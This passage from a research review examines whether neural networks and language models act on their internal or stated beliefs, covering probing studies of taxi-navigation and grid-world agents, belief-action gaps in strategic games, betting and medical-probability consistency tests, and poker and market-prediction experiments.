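In about 53 per cent of the illegal moves on the longer trips, a wrong intersection had the strongest signal, so the network acted correctly on a mistaken belief about where it was. In another 24 per cent, the correct intersection had the strongest signal, but weaker signals for other intersections still led to an illegal move. These cases are closer to acting against the best available information.

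### How far the first reading still holds

Beckmann and colleagues have shown that incoherent routes don't prove that a network's map is incoherent. Their case is particularly strong for the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection that they examined, the network located both taxis correctly, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures arose later, in the continuations. When they kept the routes the same and moved the destination from under 5 moves away to more than 60, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

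The test is also very strict. The researchers sample 30 continuations for each pair, and the pair fails if the network gives even one move a probability of 1 per cent or less. When destinations are distant, a typical continuation has about 85 moves, so one poor prediction among about 2,500 is enough to make the pair fail.

But the evidence that the network fails because it loses track of its position is less complete. If that were the cause, giving the network its true position should fix the failures, so the researchers added the correct signal after every move and measured how much the network improved.

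| Test | Without the correction | With the correction | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer trips with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Trips completed despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The correction removed most illegal moves from the longer trips but only about a quarter of the failures with detours. The remaining failures may have a different cause, but these figures don't show that they do, because a signal added at one layer may not fully correct the network's position.

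The new reading also applies only to networks trained on random walks. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion still looks right for the two networks trained on shortest paths and noisy shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably locate the taxi at only 12.7 per cent of intersections in the first and 17.1 per cent in the second. Both networks had a goal compass but almost never completed a trip with detours.

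The results depend on how researchers read a network's activity. Vafa and colleagues trained a classifier to locate the taxi from this activity, and it was right more than 90 per cent of the time in both networks. Beckmann and colleagues instead compared the activity with an average for each intersection. Low scores on their method could mean that the information is there in a less orderly form.

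The network trained on shortest paths still finds the shortest path on 97 per cent of new trips, although researchers haven't been able to recover a map from it. It fails as soon as something interrupts its plan. A better map also doesn't guarantee better driving. The smaller random-walk network completed 77.5 per cent of trips with detours and the large one completed 63.1 per cent, although researchers could read position about equally well from both.

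### Measuring the gap between belief and action

In the taxi experiments, the researchers judged moves by whether they were legal. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, 2026) instead tried to measure how far a language model's choices depart from its own beliefs and values. They ran gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, 200 times in a small grid world, for a total of 3,194 decisions. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At every step, it saw the whole grid, wrote out its reasoning, and then moved left, right, up or down.

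The researchers used probes to estimate the model's credences about where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They inferred its values from its choices, by looking for values of the possible next states that would best predict its moves. The belief–action gap is then the difference in expected value between the best move, according to these estimates, and the move the model made:

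Gap = maxₐ Σ q(s) · v(s, a) − Σ q(s) · v(s, chosen move)

where *q(s)* is the decoded credence in state *s* and *v(s, a)* is the inferred value of where move *a* leads from there.

Suppose the probes give a credence of 0.9 that the model is in a cell where moving up is worth 4 and moving right is worth 0, and a credence of 0.1 that it is in a cell where those values are reversed. Moving up has an expected value of 3.6 and moving right 0.4. If the model moves right, the gap is 3.2.

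The researchers also calculated the value of perfect information, which is how much the model could gain by finding out its true state before choosing. In the example, it could always get 4 if it knew the state, so perfect information is worth 4 − 3.6 = 0.4. Adding this to the gap gives a total regret of 3.6.

The researchers compared the model's moves after reasoning with its moves when forced to answer immediately. Entropy measures how widely a belief is spread over possibilities, so higher entropy means more uncertainty.

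| Decisions | Gap, before → after reasoning | Total regret | Entropy of decoded belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,194 | 0.467 → 0.268 | 0.681 → 0.582 | 1.494 → 2.085 |
| 2,465 where every probe was correct | 0.514 → 0.288 | 0.676 → 0.554 | 1.106 → 1.811 |
| 762 in states outside the probes' training data | 0.316 → 0.199 | 0.700 → 0.670 | 2.788 → 3.020 |

### Why the gap fell while uncertainty rose

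Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise. This is possible because the best action given a vague belief is still consistent with that belief.

However, a vaguer belief can reduce the gap even if the model chooses no better. In the example above, suppose the credence in the first cell falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Moving up is now worth 2.4 and moving right 1.6. The model still moves right, but the gap has fallen from 3.2 to 0.8, while the value of perfect information has risen from 0.4 to 1.6. In the table, the gap is also smallest in the group of decisions with the highest entropy, both before and after reasoning. Some of the fall in the gap from 0.467 to 0.268 may therefore have occurred because the decoded belief became vaguer. Total regret fell by much less, about 15 per cent overall and 4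 per cent in the states outside the probes' training data.

It is also unclear whether the model became more uncertain or the probes became less able to read its location. In new states, the probes identified the model's exact cell 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent afterwards. The later probes read the activity at the last few words of the reasoning, when the model may have already settled on a move and no longer needed to represent its location there. In a smaller set of 45 decisions, the researchers asked the model directly about its surroundings at different points in its reasoning. Its stated uncertainty fell slightly once it had settled on a move, and its answers were about 83 per cent correct both before and after.

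The estimated values are another weakness. The value model correctly predicted 29.2 per cent of moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2 per cent afterwards, while random guessing among the four possible moves would be right 25 per cent of the time. If the estimates are wrong, a sensible move can look like a departure from the model's values. The researchers also estimated values separately before and after reasoning, so the figures of 0.467 and 0.268 are based on different sets of values.

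The method doesn't fully explain the poor predictions. In a similar experiment with a four-room grid, the value model predicted the agent's moves only 45.4 per cent of the time, but when the researchers trained it on the best moves instead, it predicted those 96.0 per cent of the time. So the network's activity contained good information about which way to go, but the agent often went another way. However, we would expect the agent's moves to be harder to predict, because they depend partly on chance while the best moves follow a simple pattern.

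The clearest examples don't depend on a value model. On three occasions, gpt-oss-20b moved into a wall even though it correctly reported, when the researchers asked, that the way was blocked. There are only three such cases, and because the model answered the question separately from choosing its move, it may not have taken the wall into account when it moved.

### Changing the reasoning and changing the activity

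Okcu and colleagues also stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. Before that, the model often switched between moves, but its stated beliefs seldom changed at the same time. In only 14 of 682 switches, at least one of its answers about its surroundings went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In 66 of 161 switches from a best move to a worse one, all its answers stayed correct.

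The model's written reasoning strongly influenced its choice. The researchers gave it the grid from one decision and part of its reasoning from another. On average, it gave a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with the borrowed reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made on that grid. Adding just one sentence saying that its second choice was correct usually changed its preference. The preference always changed when the model's probability for the move it would eventually make was below 0.7, and changed 62.5 per cent of the time when that probability was at least 0.95.

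Editing the model's internal activity had much less effect. The researchers chose activity near the end of the reasoning from which they could predict how decided the model was. Adding a signal associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than a random signal of the same size did. When they replaced all the activity at up to the last 12 words or word-parts with activity from another decision, the model switched to that decision's move in 20.8 per cent of cases.

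These results don't rule out that the model's beliefs about the grid affect its actions. The researchers edited signals for moves and decisiveness, whereas Beckmann and colleagues edited the taxi's position. The model also still had access to most of its written reasoning and may have derived the same answer from it again. The researchers say only that their edits didn't reliably control the action.

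### Beliefs about an opponent

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for the same kind of gap in games where the model can't see everything that matters. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning. In the simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B each round. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model must estimate from earlier rounds. The other games were a form of poker and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one player who doesn't know a secret word.

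Probes estimated four of the five hidden facts tested, including the opponent's strategy and card, more accurately than the models did when asked. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder method of reading the models' activity.

The decoded beliefs became less consistent as play went on. In the two-action game, the correlation between each change in belief and the change that Bayes' rule requires had fallen to less than half its initial value by round 10. The models increasingly reacted too little to new evidence.

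The researchers then calculated what a model would earn by always choosing the best action for its decoded belief about the opponent. This would have raised its expected payoff in about 95 per cent of the two-action games. Llama's own play achieved only 34.4 per cent of the possible improvement over choosing at random. Acting on its decoded beliefs would have achieved 96.2 per cent of the remaining improvement.

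This is strong evidence that the models chose badly, but weaker evidence that they failed to act on their beliefs about the opponent. In one of the researchers' sample games, action B yields 9.6 or 7.9, depending on what the opponent does, and action A yields only 4.2 or 4.4, so B is better whatever the model believes. Because the payoffs are random, about half of the games will have one action that is better whatever the opponent does. When a model picks the action that is worse either way, its beliefs about the opponent can't explain the mistake.

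Part of the explanation is that the models favored the letter A. They often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best action, but gave B a much lower probability when B was best. When the researchers swapped the labels, the models still favored A, even though it now stood for the other action.

Sobotka and colleagues also tried writing the decoded belief into the prompt. This changed the models' choices considerably and reduced the preference for A, but it didn't consistently raise payoffs. The beliefs inside the network didn't reliably lead to better play either. When the researchers edited a model's internal activity to change its belief about its opponent, its play moved in the expected direction in about 70 per cent of trials of the two-action game, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. In poker, the edits to gpt-oss had almost no effect.

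Sometimes the models played better when their beliefs were harder to find. In another version of the game, the opponent was one of two types. When the prompt stated how often each type plays A, probes of the larger models identified the type more than 75 per cent of the time. When the models had to work this out from each type's payoffs, the probes' accuracy fell below 65 per cent, yet the larger models chose the best action more often. They may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without working out the type, as a model-free program would.

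### When decodable information counts as a belief

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Suppose a repair robot saves its vibration readings in a log that its planner never reads. An engineer could work out from the log that the pump is probably faulty. But if the robot calls for help with something else, it isn't acting against a belief that the pump is faulty, because it never formed one.

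Sobotka and colleagues avoid this problem partly by defining "belief" as the most accurate estimate that a simple probe can read at the point where the model chooses its action. They argue that the network's later components could easily read the same information, so a network that doesn't use it has failed to turn available information into action, whatever else guides the choice. This makes sense for engineers who want the network to perform better. But it doesn't settle whether the network's actions follow from its beliefs in the stricter sense, which would require showing that the estimate normally influences what the network does.

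Researchers also have to check that the probe isn't computing the answer itself. If a prompt lists an opponent's moves, for example, a probe might learn to count them. Sobotka and colleagues tested for this by training an equally simple predictor directly on the information in the prompt. It did much worse than the probes on most of the facts they checked, but came close on the opponent's strategy, which is nearly the same as the proportion of past rounds in which the opponent played A. They used the probe's estimate of that strategy to calculate the missed payoffs, so in those games the probe may have recovered little more than a count of past moves. But the models would also have earned higher payoffs by choosing the best action for their own stated estimates, which don't depend on a probe.

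Newer models may have less of this problem. With GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between its stated beliefs and its choices mostly disappeared in games with two actions, but returned in games with three.

### Training beliefs and actions separately

If a network can fail to use information it holds, a designer could make its actions depend on an explicit record of its beliefs. In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an agent from two language models. One writes a list of claims about the world and labels each one, from "confirmed" through "probable" and "possible" to "doubtful" or "unknown". For example, it might write that the kitchen door is locked and label this "probable". The other model, the policy, receives the goal, the list and the latest observation, and chooses an action. It doesn't receive the earlier history, so any earlier information it needs has to be in the list.

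The researchers trained both models together by trial and error. They rewarded the policy only for completing the task. They rewarded the belief model for that and for updating its claims consistently, matching the true state of the game and using a range of labels.

They trained the agent on Quest, a text adventure game, and tested it on Quest and two other games. The comparison below is with models they trained on Quest to choose actions directly.

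| Starting model | Method | Quest | Treasure | Cooking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Direct action | 56.0% | 67.5% | 51.5% | 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Agent-BRACE | 78.5% | 81.5% | 58.5% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Direct action | 74.0% | 72.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Agent-BRACE | 88.0% | 81.0% | 69.0% | 79.3% |

The average gains over direct action were 14.5 percentage points with the smaller model and 5.3 with the larger. Another method, which keeps a short record of the agent's progress, averaged 59.5 per cent with the smaller model. That was slightly better than direct action, so the lead over the best alternative was 13.3 points.

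The agent's beliefs also became more accurate as it played. The average squared error of its credences fell from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode, and the share of claims it marked "confirmed" rose from 21 to 52 per cent.

These results suggest that an explicit belief state can help an agent act well, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from separating beliefs from actions. Agent-BRACE had a second model, trained first on examples written by GPT-5.4 mini and then with rewards based on the true state of the game. The direct-action models had neither the second model nor this training. Singh and colleagues report that performance drops if they remove the joint training, the rewards for accurate beliefs or the full range of labels, so the separation isn't the only thing that contributes to the gain.

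On Cooking, the Qwen3-4B version did worse than direct action, and slightly worse than the same model with no extra training, which succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time. It also took an average of 44.6 steps, compared with 31.9 for the direct-action model. This may be because the belief model learned from Quest what to record and left out details that matter in a recipe. The policy could not then have recovered them.

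## Whether language models act on the probabilities they state

Probes require access to a network's internal activity, which outsiders don't have for many of the leading language models. But anyone can ask a model for a probability, separately ask it to make a choice, and compare the two. This comparison also matters to users, because a stated probability won't help them predict what a model will do if the model doesn't act on it.

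### Diabetes records and prediction markets

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested how seven models update their beliefs and whether their actions follow from those beliefs. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a small version of Llama 3.1.

For the updating test, the researchers gave a model some of a patient's measurements, such as age and blood glucose, and obtained its credence that the patient had diabetes. They then revealed the remaining measurements and obtained a new credence. They also asked the model how likely the new measurements were if the patient had diabetes and if the patient didn't, so they could calculate the credence Bayes' rule required.

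Suppose a model starts with a credence of 0.3 that a patient has diabetes, and gives the new measurements a probability of 0.6 if the patient has diabetes and 0.2 if not. Its new credence should be 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.14), or about 0.56. If it reports 0.8 instead, its error is about 0.24, which was typical for Llama, the most consistent model. The other models' typical errors ranged from about 0.33 to 0.50. Every model except GPT-4o also gave less accurate credences after seeing the extra measurements than before.

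However, the models did not state these credences. They often refused to give a number for a medical question, so the researchers made them answer "T" or "F" and used the probability that the network assigned to "T". A doctor who thinks diabetes is 70 per cent likely might answer "T" every time, so this method can make a moderate credence look extreme.

The betting test used open questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The researchers obtained each model's credence both from its true-or-false answer and by asking it for a number. They then showed the model the market's probability and asked it to bet according to its beliefs. If a model's credence is 0.7 and the market's probability is 0.5, the model should bet on "yes". It should stake all its money if its goal is to maximise the expected amount it ends up with, and 40 per cent if its goal is to maximise the expected logarithm of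 that amount.

No model chose the side implied by its credence more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models chose the wrong side in most cases. Under the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the ones their credences implied than not betting would have been. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so they weren't simply unable to do the calculation. Their choices of side under the two goals had a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.90, so the bets followed a stable pattern, though not the one implied by their credences.

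The models saw the market's probability only after giving their credences, which complicates this result because a sensible forecaster might then move towards the market. If the model with a credence of 0.7 moved to 0.6, it should bet less, but still on "yes". Partial updating can therefore explain small bets but not bets on the wrong side. However, the prompt described the market as fair, and a model that fully accepted the market's probability would have no reason to prefer either side.

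Pal and colleagues also told the models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether they changed them. A consistent model should keep its confident answers more often than its uncertain ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfect consistency, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. But the score depended heavily on how the researchers measured confidence. On one set of factual questions, Llama scored 0.64 when they measured confidence by sampling repeated answers, and −0.89 when they used the probability the network assigned to its answer. So at least some of the apparent gap between belief and action may come from how the researchers measured belief.

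### Whether "true" and "false" add up to one

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' probability judgements often break the rules of probability in ways that resemble people's mistakes. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, tested the simplest of these rules in simulations of how opinions spread. Each simulated person is a language model. In each round, it receives a claim, its own credence from the previous round and its neighbours' credences, then reports a new credence.

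Imel and Qi reversed everything in the prompt except the evidence. For example, if a token is either red or blue, they replaced "the token is red" with "the token is blue", and a credence of 0.75 with 0.25. The two prompts contain the same information, so the model's two answers should add up to 1.

The probabilities a model gives to a claim and its opposite should add up to 1. In 2,304 situations from a simulation, those from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, added up to 1.18 on average. On 48 real claims from fact-checking organisations their sum averaged 1.19, but the typical pair missed 1 by 0.33, because sums above and below 1 partly cancelled out. Two other small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, also failed this test on 24 artificial problems with exactly two possible outcomes. Changing a claim to its opposite caused an inconsistency two to ten times as large as rewording it without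 changing its meaning did, so the models weren't just sensitive to wording.

When the prompt for an artificial problem included evidence of what had happened, however, about three quarters of Qwen's and Llama's pairs added up to exactly 1.

These inconsistencies can affect later rounds, because the models respond to their own earlier reports. Imel and Qi started two simulated groups with opposite claims and opposite credences. If the models had been consistent, the groups would have remained mirror images. After five rounds, the groups had diverged for all three models, but when the prompt included evidence, the gap between Qwen's groups stayed about the same after the first round.

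A simple repair is to ask both questions and average the answers. If a model gives 0.70 to red and 0.48 to blue, its second answer implies 0.52 for red, so the average is 0.61 for red and 0.39 for blue. These are the nearest coherent credences, and De Bona and Staffel's result guarantees that moving to them lowers the total squared error. The guarantee doesn't extend to later rounds, because the repaired answers change the models' later inputs. By the last round, the repair had lowered all three models' error, averaged over the two wordings. But only Gemma had a lower error than with the better of its two original wordings.

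Larger models may be more consistent. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that leading models rarely contradicted themselves when asked the same question several times, whereas models given narrow extra training often did. But a model can pass this test with incoherent credences, for example by always giving 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its opposite.

### What choices must look like if the stated probability explains them

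In the betting test, the researchers told the models what to maximise. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked whether a model's choices could follow from its stated probabilities under any goal at all. They allow for some randomness in its choices by supposing that it picks the probabilities *q(a)* of its possible actions to maximise

Σ q(a) · U(a) − C(q)

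where *U(a)* is the expected utility of action *a*, calculated from the stated probability, and *C* is a penalty that makes the agent spread its choices. With one common penalty, an agent choosing between actions worth 2 and 1 picks the better one about 73 per cent of the time.

Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind could have made a set of choices if they meet two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** among cases with the same stated probability, the action gives no further information about the truth.
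- **Monotonicity:** as the stated probability rises, choices shift towards actions that are worth relatively more if the claim is true.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 probability of heart disease but diagnoses it in only some of them. If half of the patients it diagnoses have the disease and only a fifth of the others do, the model fails sufficiency, because it has used information that its stated probability leaves out. It would fail monotonicity if it diagnosed the disease less often in patients it gave a higher probability.

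The utilities can depend on the action and on whether the patient has the disease, but not on anything else about the patient. Without that restriction, we could find utilities to fit any choices, as Shah's example of the twitching creature illustrates.

The researchers tested four models on heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children. They asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. For each decision, the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. To measure how much information the stated probability left out, they predicted each patient's true condition from that probability, then checked how much the prediction improved when they added the model's decision.

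| Model | Average reduction in squared error from adding the decision | Tasks on which choices clearly shifted as monotonicity requires |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

No model met the sufficiency condition on any task, according to the researchers' main statistical test. Most models' failures were small, and the average reductions in the table for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning could be due to chance. The models did worse on the heart disease task, with an average reduction of 16 per cent. Only Llama 4 Scout clearly violated the monotonicity condition, and only on the fever task. Six other cases were unclear because the models' choices were compatible with the condition but may not have shifted at all.

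A model can fail sufficiency without having one belief for talking and another for acting. Suppose its underlying estimates for two patients are 0.2 and 0.4, but it reports 0.3 for both because its answers vary a little each time. If its decisions follow the underlying estimates, they will contain information that the reports don't. Meeting both conditions wouldn't prove that the reports are sincere, since a model could misreport its beliefs in a way that fits its choices.

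The same study tested coherence. The probability of disease that a model gives a patient should equal the average of the probabilities it would give after learning some further fact, weighted by how likely it thinks each possibility is. For example, if a model gives 0.5 for smokers and 0.3 for non-smokers, and thinks a patient is equally likely to be either, it should give that patient 0.4. The models' answers typically broke this rule by much more than the answers of a statistical model trained on the true frequencies. Models that did well on the decision tests did not reliably do well on this one, which supports treating coherence and acting on beliefs as separate requirements.

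### One hidden number for each case

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat a stated probability as only one imperfect sign of what a model believes. They suppose that the model has a single hidden credence *z* for each case, and that all its answers about the case depend on *z*, with some randomness. If so, an observer should be able to estimate *z* from some of the answers and use it to predict the others.

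They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and judged whether a given player was a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

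Each model answered 16 prompts about each case, writing out its reasoning first. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, as a range and in words. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. The other 12 described decisions with thresholds of 5, 10, 20 and 33.3 per cent, each in three ways. For a threshold of 20 per cent, the three versions were:

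| Framing | What the prompt said |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20% |
| Costs | Missing a case is four times as bad as screening someone who is healthy |
| Bet | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, and lose 1 if not |

An agent that maximises expected utility, and values points equally whatever happens, should say yes to all three versions or no to all three.

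Smolin and Wilder link *z* to each yes-or-no decision with the formula

logit(probability of yes) = a + b · logit(z)

where logit(*x*) is the natural logarithm of *x* ÷ (1 − *x*). The numbers *a* and *b* differ from prompt to prompt but are the same for every case, and *b* must be positive, so a higher credence always makes "yes" more likely. Without such limits, a single number could encode any pattern of answers. They estimated *a* and *b* from one group of cases. For new cases, they estimated *z* from the three answers about likelihood and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse.

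They measured success mainly by concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions rank in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95 in all three domains, and weaker models scored much lower. For the best models, the stated probability alone had more than 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive power of the other answers combined.

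Smolin and Wilder also estimated the formula without one framing or one domain, then tested it on the one they had left out. Its predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models. This is better evidence of a shared belief than fitting answers the observer has already seen. We learn little from an ascribed belief unless it predicts new choices, and the same is true of Elga and Rayo's access tables.

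### How a shared belief can produce inconsistent choices

A model with a single credence can still answer equivalent questions differently, because its decision threshold can vary with how a question is framed. In Smolin and Wilder's formula, the threshold is the value of *z* at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. Suppose a model's credence that a patient has kidney disease is 0.25, and *b* is 3. If its threshold is 0.2 for screening and 0.3 for the equivalent bet, it will choose screening about 70 per cent of the time and accept the bet about 32 per cent of the time.

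If a model requires a higher credence to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another framing, its choices don't fit a single expected-utility rule with the stated payoffs. Both choices can still depend on the same credence, and an observer who knew the two thresholds could then predict them well. Smolin and Wilder found this pattern often in weaker models, and they note that caution about betting could explain it without any irrationality. The strongest model they plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the thresholds in its instructions and was largely free of framing effects.

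A high concordance doesn't show that a model follows its instructions. Concordance measures only whether the predictions rank cases correctly, so a model that always waited for twice the stated threshold could have a perfect score.

The binary questions are a more serious limit. One number can describe a credence in a yes-or-no question, but a doctor choosing between three diagnoses needs at least two, and they have to be consistent with each other. Smolin and Wilder also never asked models how likely the event was not to happen. A model that gave 0.6 to kidney disease and 0.6 to its absence could do well on their test and fail Imel and Qi's.

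Separate mechanisms could also produce similar answers. For example, a patient's age might raise both a model's stated probability and its willingness to screen, even if the model calculated the two independently. Smolin and Wilder looked for signs of a second belief by giving each case two hidden numbers, but this didn't noticeably improve the predictions. An interpretationist would count predictions this good as evidence of a real belief.

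A model's belief can change as it reasons, even when the prompt stays the same. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. To predict a decision, an observer should therefore usually ask for a probability in the same conversation, after the model has done the relevant reasoning.

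### Poker players who do what they say

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) divides acting on a belief into two steps. A model first draws a conclusion from its reasoning, such as "call", and then carries it out. Wang tested the steps separately in simulated games of Texas Hold'em poker.

The models almost always acted on their conclusions. When they had to state the conclusion on a labelled line, their actions differed from it in 0.7 per cent of decisions for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Wang used a program to find the conclusion in ordinary text, the apparent rate of inconsistency was 26 per cent for Haiku and 22 per cent for Gemini, but the program often identified an option that the model had mentioned but not chosen as the conclusion.

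This agreement is less impressive if the model has settled on an action before it states a conclusion. Okcu and colleagues found that, in a grid world, gpt-oss-20b's preferred move almost always stopped changing before the model wrote down its choice, typically 523 words or word-parts earlier.

The step from reasoning to conclusion was less reliable. Wang had Haiku state its chance of winning, the pot odds, a rule for comparing them, and its decision. The pot odds are the share of the final pot that a player must pay to stay in. For example, a player who pays 20 to compete for a final pot of 120 has pot odds of 0.167, and should stay in only if her chance of winning is higher. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

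In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, restated the rule correctly, and then called when the rule required a raise. Mistakes of this kind made up a third of the errors that Wang could classify. The others came from poor estimates or from cases close to a threshold. Haiku misapplied the rule in 218 cases, and in 99.5 per cent of them it chose a more cautious action than the rule required. Such mistakes made up only 8 per cent of DeepSeek-Reasoner's classifiable errors.

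When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, such mistakes fell from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions. So some of the mistakes came from caution that instructions could reduce, rather than from an inability to compare two numbers.

Haiku's departures from the rule weren't necessarily bad poker, however. The rule was a simplification. Comparing the chance of winning with the pot odds tells a player whether staying in is worthwhile, but not whether to call or raise. The results show that Haiku often failed to follow a rule it had just stated, but they don't show how much money this cost it, because Wang didn't judge the models by their winnings.

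### When a display changes the choice but not the probability

In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked twelve models questions that nobody can reliably answer in advance, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. The models could give a prediction with a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counted any prediction as a commitment, even one with a probability close to 50 per cent.

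| What the model saw | Share of cases in which it made a prediction |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The current price and an earlier one | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| The same kind of panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The models' stated probabilities barely changed. On average, they were 4.7 percentage points away from 50 per cent when the models saw only the question, and 7.7 points away when they saw the full panel. The predictions were also poor. With the full panel, their average squared error was 0.281, which is worse than the 0.25 that comes from saying 50 per cent every time.

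In a second experiment, about cryptocurrency prices, Aggarwal tested whether the models were responding to the information in the panel. The models made predictions 24.5 per cent of the time with a short panel and 37.6 per cent with a full one. When he replaced every number in the full panel with figures from another date, the models still made predictions 36.8 per cent of the time.

Models varied widely around these averages. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 4.2 per cent with the short panel to 62.5 per cent with the full one, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from zero to 45.8 per cent. Three models made predictions in at least 88 per cent of cases whatever they saw. Four never made one, although most answers from one of them, Qwen3.7-plus, were unreadable. The pattern also depended on the questions. Haiku never made a prediction in another set, which covered cryptocurrency, sport and weather.

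Aggarwal concludes that the models can recognise an unpredictable question but don't use that judgement when deciding whether to answer. When he asked them to classify the question first, they called it unpredictable 90 per cent of the time, and after doing so they almost never made a prediction. The share of cases with a prediction fell from 54.0 to 10.2 per cent. A similarly long instruction to be thorough lowered it only to 47.6 per cent. The models resemble Egan's parent who forgets to collect the children from school, in that they seem to have the relevant information but need a prompt to use it.

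But the steady probabilities don't show that the models acted against their beliefs. A model that thinks a price rise is 52 per cent likely can honestly say so. The prompt didn't specify what the model would gain or lose by answering, so its decision threshold was unclear. If Aggarwal counted only predictions at least 15 percentage points from 50 per cent, the rate with the full panel would be 7.5 per cent instead of 54.0 per cent.

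Displaying the indicators may also have raised the models' estimate of their own skill at the task, even though it hardly changed their estimate of the outcome. In a smaller experiment with seven models, Aggarwal increased the number of indicators from none to seven. The share of cases in which the models made a prediction rose from zero to 50 per cent, and their ratings of their own predictive edge rose from 2.0 to 14.1.

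The test would be clearer if each option had a payoff. Suppose a correct prediction gains 10 points, a wrong one loses 10 and declining gains 2. Predicting then has a higher expected score than declining only if the probability of being correct is above 0.6. If a full panel still made a model predict more often while its stated probability stayed below 0.6, the model would be choosing the option with the lower expected score, judged by its own stated probability.

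Training also changed the link between judgement and choice. Aggarwal trained a small model on 540 artificial examples, mostly about things like dice, coins and timers. Afterwards, the model made no predictions on the original market questions and usually declined unpredictable questions in other domains. But the training failed when the required answer format left no room for written reasoning.

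### Whether the results conflict

Most of these results are compatible because they concern different steps. Imel and Qi compared a model's credences with one another, so a model could fail their test and still act on whichever credence a question brought up. Wang's models nearly always did what they had concluded, but their conclusions didn't always follow from the probabilities and rules they had stated. Haiku could therefore carry out its poker decisions very reliably and still be influenced by a panel of invented figures when deciding whether to answer a question about cryptocurrency prices.

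Pal and colleagues' betting test and Smolin and Wilder's predictions come closest to a real disagreement, because both compare stated probabilities with choices. The difference may be partly due to the models, since the two studies had none in common and Smolin and Wilder's results for weaker models were also poor.

But the methods differ too. Smolin and Wilder's models reasoned before every answer and had the same facts about a case each time. Pal and colleagues' models saw the market's probability only when they bet. Smolin and Wilder also estimated each model's thresholds from its behaviour, whereas Pal and colleagues required each model to bet on the side its credence favoured, given the market's probability. Suppose a model bets "yes" only when its credence is at least 0.15 above the market's probability, and "no" otherwise. With a credence of 0.6 and a market probability of 0.5, it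 would bet "no" although its credence favours "yes". An observer who knew this rule could still predict the bet from the model's credence.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same models both tests, with the market's probability visible before they state their own.
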